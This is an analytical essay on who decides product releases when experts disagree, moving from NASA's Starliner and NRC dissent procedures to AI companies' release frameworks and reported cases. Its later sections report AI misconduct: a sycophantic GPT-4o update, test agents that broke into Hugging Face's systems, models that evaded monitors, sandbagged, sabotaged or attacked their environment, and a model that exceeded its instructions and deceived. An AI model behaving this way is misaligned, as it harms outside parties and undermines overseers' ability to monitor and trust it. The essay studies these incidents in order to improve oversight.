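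Formal dissent was also limited because it sends a dispute up through NASA's own hierarchy, and Boeing was outside it. One interviewee told the investigators that there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams. Neither Roulette nor The Space Review mentions anyone filing a formal dissent, though someone may have. A dissenter would first have needed to know which meeting had made the decision. The safety panel found the relationship between a Boeing-led management meeting and a later NASA-led board unclear, and Houston Press quotes the investigators on "unclear roles". Engineers went to every meeting in case the crew's return was decided there. According to Scientific American, people outside Boeing and the crew programme felt especially excluded.

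None of this required anyone to punish a dissenter. The safety panel had seen no evidence of overt reprisals at NASA and thought them "exceedingly unlikely", though it was watching for disdainful responses that might silence people. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Michael Roberto, a management scholar who studied the Columbia accident, wrote that he saw the same difficulty in voicing dissent again. Contempt in a meeting can probably deter an engineer from dissenting almost as well as a threat to her job. At Boeing, however, some employees were worried about retaliation itself. An expert panel told the FAA that some of the staff who certify aircraft on its behalf doubted that the company's reporting system would protect them.

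NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The safety panel thinks NASA should have declared a mishap, or at least a close call, soon after docking, because that would have made clear who would decide how to return the crew. It now wants NASA to make such declarations promptly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. Providing enough resources may be the hardest, since SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. No astronauts will fly on Starliner before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try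 again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### The right to a written answer

At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an established decision or policy normally talks to a supervisor first. If that fails, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A senior manager then appoints a small panel that was not involved in the original decision, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel interviews people, examines the documents and writes a report. The manager decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official. Under a separate non-concurrence procedure, staff can attach an objection to a document before managers approve it.

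Employees rarely file differing professional opinions. The agency has a few thousand staff and in recent years has usually received fewer than ten a year. With so few cases, a success rate would not be very informative, and some outcomes are hard to classify as success or failure.

Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued in the early 1990s that the agency was letting power plants keep cracked steam generator tubes in service on weak evidence. These thin tubes separate radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbines. In 2001, a group from the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety found merit in several of his points but concluded that plants could keep using the criteria he disputed. The NRC did not reverse its decision, though it took up some of his points in its research.

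Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, lost more clearly. He filed in 2013, after geologists had found a new fault near the reactors. The dispute was largely over which of the earthquake limits in the plant's licence should apply to the new estimates of shaking. Peck thought the estimates exceeded the relevant limit and that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown it was safe. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The reactors ran throughout. The NRC published the file, so anyone can read his argument and the agency's reasons for rejecting it.

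Employees may rarely use the process because supervisors settle most disagreements informally, or because they think filing is useless or dangerous. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals, the NRC found that some employees who had raised differing views believed doing so had damaged their careers, and that others were afraid to try. In 2016, seven of its electrical engineers raised a concern about reactors' power supplies through a petition procedure meant mainly for the public. They may have preferred a public answer, but their choice does not suggest much confidence in the internal process.

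### When experts disagree about a test

These four rules developed in fields with long experience and fairly detailed standards. Suppose the grid-balancing model causes a blackout in 3 of 200 simulated winter nights, and nobody has set an acceptable number of failures. One expert thinks the simulated sensors freeze far more often than real ones, so the result is reassuring. Another thinks the simulation leaves out the worst storms, so the true risk is higher.

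A rule against editing works well when two experts disagree, because it needs no agreed standard and both readings can go to the chief executive in the experts' own words. He may be unable to judge the dispute, so he also needs something like the red team's summary and enough time to question both sides. The rule has to protect both experts, because if it covers only the head of testing, the chief executive may get only one interpretation, confidently stated and unedited.

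A personal signature would work worst here. A Qualified Person checks a batch against an existing specification, but this signatory would have to write the specification herself, including how many blackouts a town should accept. Personal blame would also distort her choice. Suppose a safe release does one unit of good and an unsafe one does five units of harm. Release is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 17%. If she gets only a tenth of the credit for a good release but all the blame for a bad one, it is in her interest to refuse whenever that chance is above about 2%. An employer who can replace her may put just as much pressure on her to approve. A signature would be more useful if it certified something narrower, such as that the company ran the listed tests on the version it is about to sell and that the report includes every failure.

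Separate management depends on knowledgeable people with no stake in the product, but in a young field most people who understand the technology work for the companies that build it. The power to refuse waivers is also of little use before there are requirements to waive. The Columbia board's proposal to let the independent engineers decide what counts as an anomaly would work better in such a field. Someone not involved in the sales plan could then declare the three blackouts a problem that needs an explanation, even though nobody yet knows how serious it is.

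The right to a written answer also works without a settled standard, because the decider has to give reasons whether or not a rule exists. But it can be slow. An NRC panel can take months, whereas Anthropic allowed 24 hours of testing before its staff could start using Mythos Preview. A faster version would need a short deadline and probably a smaller panel. The record would still be useful later, because the next storm season may show which expert read the simulation correctly.

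All four also need a default for when experts disagree, and they differ sharply on what it is. An uncertified batch stays in the warehouse. A disputed reactor normally keeps running, and a warhead remains in the stockpile unless someone acts on the director's doubts. On Starliner, people at the same meetings apparently disagreed about which side had to prove its case. If the grid company's rules don't set a default, the sale will probably go ahead on the planned date, because the contract has a deadline but there is none for settling the argument about frozen sensors.

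## What AI companies' written rules say about who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules on what happens when tests suggest that a model is dangerous. Unlike the grid company's contract, these rules require someone to approve a release. The companies revise them often. They first wrote them voluntarily, but laws in Europe and California now require something similar.

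The rules cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to dangers on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and improving AI itself. The framework would not help the evaluator who found that the grid-balancing model misreads frozen sensors, because a blackout in one town is far below that scale. She would have to rely on the company's ordinary product reviews.

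A better test case is a new model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. All three companies treat that ability as a reason for special safeguards, but they send the finding to different people.

### OpenAI: advisers recommend and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, with the score that would cause concern set in advance. They compile the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's framework does not specify who writes this report. Its Preparedness team would be the obvious choice, but the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

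The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. The framework's two thresholds are "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a beginner with a known weapon, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development too.

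Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves out. The group can recommend release, request more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". He or his designate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disagreements among them.

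The group has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. It also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. These powers may give it more authority than its advisory role suggests, since staff are unlikely to test for a danger that no threat model describes.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information, and the board itself can reverse a decision. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano had evaluated frontier models for the US government, and Kolter is a professor of machine learning, so the committee is better placed than most boards to read a capability report without help. But the framework does not require anyone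 to show the committee that report before release. Under the framework, the committee is entitled to "visibility into processes" and anything else it requests, but its members need to know what to request.

After the decision, any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for release, but not the group's recommendation. If the chief executive rejected the recommendation, outsiders might never find out.

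Three OpenAI documents from 2026 add detail about the process. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It refers readers to the earlier framework for details of who decides. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues certain training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release. The last two documents therefore give some attention to the earlier choices in the series as well.

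### Anthropic: two executives decide and the board usually hears afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties its main procedure to a periodic Risk Report rather than to each release. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed first on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a report. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees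 have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

A critic inside Anthropic can therefore expect their written comments to reach the directors, though normally after the executives have decided, and nobody has to reply. The policy does not say what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Its wording suggests that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. That veto could be fragile, because the policy does not say who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them.

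Anthropic's board gets a stronger role when the company argues that a risk is acceptable because other companies' models already impose much the same risk. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Giving each a veto is sensible here, because a company can easily believe that "someone else will do it anyway" when believing it is profitable. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. To do so, OpenAI must admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Those conditions restrict the company's conduct more tightly than Anthropic's rule does, but they do not require the board's consent.

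A model that might help a weapon-maker could well be ready for sale between two Risk Reports. If it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish an analysis when it releases the model. For internal deployment, the company has 30 days to publish after concluding that a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about individual models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets regular briefings, but the policy gives neither the Trust nor the board a specific role in approving an ordinary release.

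Outside reviewers have a small guaranteed role. Anthropic must use one if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, so the comments will usually come too late to affect the executives' decision. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may catch errors, but it is Anthropic's own model and so is not an independent reviewer.

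The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks. This fits Anthropic's statement that its policy had not required it to keep Mythos Preview off general sale, a decision it made because of the model's hacking ability.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment is less firm in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures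 that it has not yet matched.

Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that it might be impossible for any company to meet the strictest requirements alone.

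These reasons are plausible, since a rule that applies when a model crosses a threshold is not much use if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it. But the rewrite also gave the executives more discretion, because they now have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The new version took effect on the same day that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The timing does not prove a connection, but the company was relaxing its promise just as its models were becoming much more dangerous.

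Later revisions expanded the Trust's powers but reduced employees' access to information. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Trust to request an outside review and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers. Until Version 3.4, in July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full Risk Report. Anthropic now has to show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal cuts. The company explained that some information important to the risk assessment is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, but the policy does not specify who they are, so the person best able to interpret a worrying result may not be among them.

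Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research twice in five months, in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, can also propose changes to the thresholds. The board must approve these changes after consulting the Trust.

### Google DeepMind: approval by a council

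Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) described how it approves models that reach such a level for misuse. Staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, which the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews. The model becomes generally available only if that body approves.

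It is less clear which body this is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared several companies' arrangements in *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025). The comparison lists the bodies that version 2.0 of the framework gave as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. This does not show which council would decide about a given model, or what would happen if two of them disagreed.

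In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a fuller assessment process, which includes explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework then added a governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, welcomed the new capability levels and tighter security but called the governance section "thin". It also found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

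On paper, a council that must approve a release is a stronger check than an advisory group that the chief executive can ignore. Much depends on whether the council is made up of safety specialists, who would have a real veto, or product executives, who would mostly be management themselves.

### The three companies compared

The table applies the five degrees of involvement to a release. The entries for Google DeepMind are based on its 2025 descriptions, except the entry for outside experts.

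| Who | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the model | Consulted, through the Capabilities Report | Consulted; specialists draft the Risk Report | Consulted, through the safety case |
| Internal reviewers | Safety Advisory Group: consulted, with its reasoning on file | Other staff: consulted, with their comments passed to the board | A council: veto over general availability |
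| Chief executive | Sole decision, unless the board reverses it | Decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who apparently has a veto | No role described |
| Board | Can reverse the decision | Informed; has a veto when the argument depends heavily on rivals | No role described |
| Outside experts | Consulted when the company chooses | Consulted; review compulsory only in some cases | Consulted "where required or appropriate" |

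Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully provides the third degree, dissent on record. Both keep some written record of their reviewers' views, but the person deciding does not have to answer objections in writing before release. Both also let employees report suspected breaches of the rules, but this is little help to an evaluator who thinks the chief executive followed them and still made a bad decision.

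### What the law adds

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, signatories are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can meet this standard by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Keeping monitoring separate in this way resembles NASA's separation of technical authority from project management.

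The Code also requires companies to give these people adequate resources, including staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring that knowledge of a model's capabilities reach the people responsible for a decision. But the company initially judges how much access is enough, and the Code leaves the release decision to the company.

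OpenAI has given the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks "for EU purposes". The subsidiary's directors will see material changes to the framework, but OpenAI does not say what they will learn about a particular model. They will probably depend heavily on colleagues in San Francisco, who also have to satisfy the parent company's board.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must describe their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not specify who should make the decision, so a company could comply while giving its chief executive complete discretion. OpenAI's framework for complying with the law uses a threshold of more than 50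 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far lower than the threshold in its voluntary framework. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53, with a section on how to decide whether to proceed.

A company's promises are enforceable under this law only if they are part of the framework it publishes to comply. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, and OpenAI also keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate. OpenAI's legal framework refers to the appendix of the voluntary one that sets out who decides, and lawyers could disagree about whether this makes the appendix binding. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, while OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to its legal framework to publish the change.

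### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's comparison was part of an index in which a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators of safety practice. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five did better than a D. On risk governance, the institute found no published safety framework for three companies. A fourth had a framework with no identifiable oversight body, and a fifth left release decisions to a "leadership team" without making clear who was on it.

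These grades are useful for finding missing rules, but they are a weaker guide to how companies make decisions in practice, because the panel relied largely on what companies had published or chosen to disclose. All three leading companies have also revised or added to their rules since the panel graded them.

In July 2026 the institute called on OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would turn the group's advice into a veto. The change would achieve little by itself, because the same leadership appoints the members and the chair. The chief executive could still choose people unlikely to make unwelcome recommendations, so the group would also need members whom he could not replace.

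### The case for leaving the last word with executives

In its framework, OpenAI justifies this arrangement only briefly, with the remark about filibusters. If the group had to agree, it could stop a release by not reaching a conclusion. This worry is reasonable, but the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and a deadline would prevent most deliberate delay.

A better argument is that the advisers are responsible only for judging catastrophic risk, while the chief executive also has to consider what users would gain, what the law requires and what rivals might release instead. Fear of blame may make advisers refuse too often, whereas a chief executive has reasons to care about both safety and usefulness. People also know whom to question afterwards, which is harder with a committee whose members can plausibly blame one another. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, and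 a regulator or court can ask him to explain himself.

This argument assumes that someone with power over the chief executive finds out when he overrules his advisers. OpenAI's framework does not specifically require him to tell the board committee, and he does not have to tell the public. If his directors do not find out, he is not very accountable for rejecting the advice. The argument is also weaker when the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, who cannot dismiss him.

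Anthropic's rule about rivals suggests a compromise in which executives still make ordinary decisions, but directors must approve those that depend on an especially convenient argument. This resembles the ceiling in the formal models, where an expert decides freely up to a fixed limit. OpenAI could similarly require the committee's consent only when the chief executive wants to release a model against his advisers' recommendation.

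### Checking whether companies follow their rules

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its published commitments. Such allegations can be hard to settle even when the rule is public. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, if a model has Critical cyber ability, the company should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model that OpenAI expects to reach that level also needs extra safeguards during development.

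On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might meet it. The announcement also set out the safeguards that such a model requires. To tell whether OpenAI kept to the rule, an outsider would need to know when it finished specifying those safeguards and what work on Astra continued until then. Even with that information, people could disagree about what counts as "further development", such as whether it includes training meant to make the model safer.

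Rules with numbers are easier to check. The charge that Anthropic missed its deadline for explaining the risks of Mythos was fairly simple to examine because the policy gave a number of days.

Nobody outside these companies can check, even roughly, how often decision-makers reject technical advice. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but its framework does not commit it to publishing how many recommendations leadership has rejected. Anthropic's policy does not require it to report how often the two executives who decide went ahead despite strong internal objections. A published count of zero would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's leadership might have accepted every recommendation because it took the advice seriously, or the advisers, who serve one-year terms, might have learned not to recommend anything leadership would reject.

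## Reported AI release decisions, 2019 to 2026

Published accounts of particular decisions can show that AI executives reject technical advice, and sometimes how this happens, but outsiders can't count how often it does. The sources include the companies' own explanations, anonymous employees, and a former director with a grievance. Few identify the person who made the decision.

### Two early launches

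In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. Its researchers worried that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news, so the company published only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model's builders helped make the decision and explained it publicly at the time, so it is fairly well documented.

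Releasing GPT-2 in stages made sense because OpenAI meant to publish the weights and could not take them back afterward. It could look for misuse of one version before publishing a larger one. Nobody could be sure in February 2019 that the model was as harmless as it now looks. OpenAI did not fully control the timing, however, because in August two recent graduates published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original.

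OpenAI's board apparently played no part in the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a May 2024 podcast that nobody had told the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying. Toner had voted in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made the claim while accusing him of withholding information and lying, so she is not a neutral witness. But her claim is specific, and OpenAI could probably have disproved it if it were false. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute, did not address the claim in his reply, quoted in Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*, but said a review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development.

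OpenAI's management may not have thought the launch of ChatGPT needed the board's attention. The product was a chat interface for a type of model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and its popularity surprised the company. Under today's company frameworks, which mostly deal with dangerous new abilities, the launch probably would not have gone to the board either.

### A feeling against a measurement

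On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

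Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was overriding the testers' "vibe checks" on the basis of automated tests and A/B results (Willison, 2025). This is fair, but none of the testers had explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no specific test for it before release. Apparently nobody connected that risk with the testers' sense that something was wrong with this version.

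The A/B results also deserved less weight than they got. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update would probably do well in such a test, as would a good one. If both are equally likely to do well, a good result doesn't help distinguish them, so the testers' unease was some of the best evidence available.

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 17% chance of being faulty. Most of these warnings would still be false alarms, and a company that cancelled every such update would waste a lot of work. But a 17% chance easily justifies spending a few days finding out what the testers have noticed.

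OpenAI's account is good evidence that the company ignored a warning from its testers, since a company has little reason to make that up. It is weaker evidence of how strongly the testers objected and who overruled them, because OpenAI wrote only that "we" had a decision to make.

### Mythos Preview and the public left behind

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The decision is one of the best documented cases, largely because of the model's 244-page system card. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic limited access to selected partners to give defenders a head start before other developers had equally capable models.

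*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay from about four months after the model's first internal use, argues that delaying public release may do more harm than good. If a model that helps build its successor has harmful aims or serves only a few people, it could pass those aims on before anyone considers a public release. Testing the successor at that point may be too late, because it might be able to appear safe and competition would push the company to release it. People outside the company, who have only older models, would underestimate what already exists and have less time to respond. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment.

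The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that the case for delay may be stronger for biological weapons, which are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. It also concedes that public release gives rivals a better tool for their own AI research, which it describes as plausibly the biggest drawback. It still concludes, tentatively, that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

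That conclusion seems too strong for Mythos. Fable 5, a comparable model with safeguards, went on sale only 15 weeks after Mythos was first used internally. During that time, defenders could fix flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. The public also knew Mythos existed because Anthropic had published its results. But if a company withheld several models in a row, or published nothing about them, outsiders could fall much further behind, and the essay's argument would be hard to rebut.

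### A warning that took eight weeks to understand

A serious incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports the essay's claim that danger often comes from something other than release. During internal tests, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model that it had never intended to release.

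The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw unauthorised communication and internet access by agents | Leaders handling the later incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
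| 5 July | An outage the day before had drawn attention to the agents' activity | Security staff opened an incident and made repairs, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | A further alert reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating more widely |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity with the breach at Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement the next day |

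The agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face by 11 July, so both early sightings and the first security incident came before the damage. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Knowledge was scattered, as it was at Boeing. A team had seen the behaviour in May, but the leaders who responded in July did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Giving the team a veto would have helped only if its members had realised that the behaviour was worth stopping. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether they tried to warn anyone. The on-call staff had a chance to stop the test on 27 June, but it was already running and would continue unless they found a reason to intervene.

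These signals look clearer in hindsight. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that summer and how many proved harmless. If they received hundreds, letting one test continue might have been reasonable at the time, even though the system that produced so many alerts was unreasonable.

The evidence for May and June is also weaker than the evidence for July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so readers mostly have to trust OpenAI about the earlier weeks. Its account of those weeks is at least unflattering, since a company protecting its reputation would prefer to have noticed nothing before July.

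### Astra goes on sale, but its successor does not

That investigation was still under way on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Staff had run the decisive tests over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

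OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, and the company restarted a large training run on 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

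On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers.

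The case for releasing Astra had two main parts. First, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, in a test of the model's own conduct based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

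But OpenAI also admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors checked for signs of trouble, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

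The admission weakens the evidence from the other tests. If there is a 20% chance before testing that a model would break its restrictions in real use, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if such a model would reveal this in tests 90% of the time, but only to about 11% if it would reveal it half the time. Outsiders can't tell which detection rate is closer to the truth for Astra. The tests were also still changing. By 22 September, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of the alignment evaluations in the model's system card.

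Critics thought OpenAI had taken too great a risk. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded that researchers could not understand or confidently control the model. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter questioning the decision to launch so soon after a failure to contain the company's agents. The critics relied mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so they disagreed with the company more about how much risk to accept than about the facts. OpenAI did not say in either September announcement what its Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

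On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

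Part of the reason may be that these results were easy to act on. Executives can argue about what a tester means by "slightly off", which would also explain why OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. But anyone can understand the standard that a new model should be no more deceptive than the old one. Astra had passed that kind of comparison with Sol on most of the published measures, though not on monitorability.

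Other explanations fit just as well. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, so it gave up less by skipping a version. It was also under investigation over the Hugging Face breach, and releasing a more deceptive model a few weeks later would have been hard to defend. The public record does not show that the chief executive wanted to go ahead with the release, so it does not show whether the safety staff could have stopped it against his wishes.

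### Employees who doubt that release is safe

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the strongest unreleased models could ever be sold safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

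Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies had discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit before safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said that its responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security. Anthropic's reply is a good objection to keeping models for internal use, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. The reply does not address the employees' other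 complaint, that decision-makers underestimate the danger.

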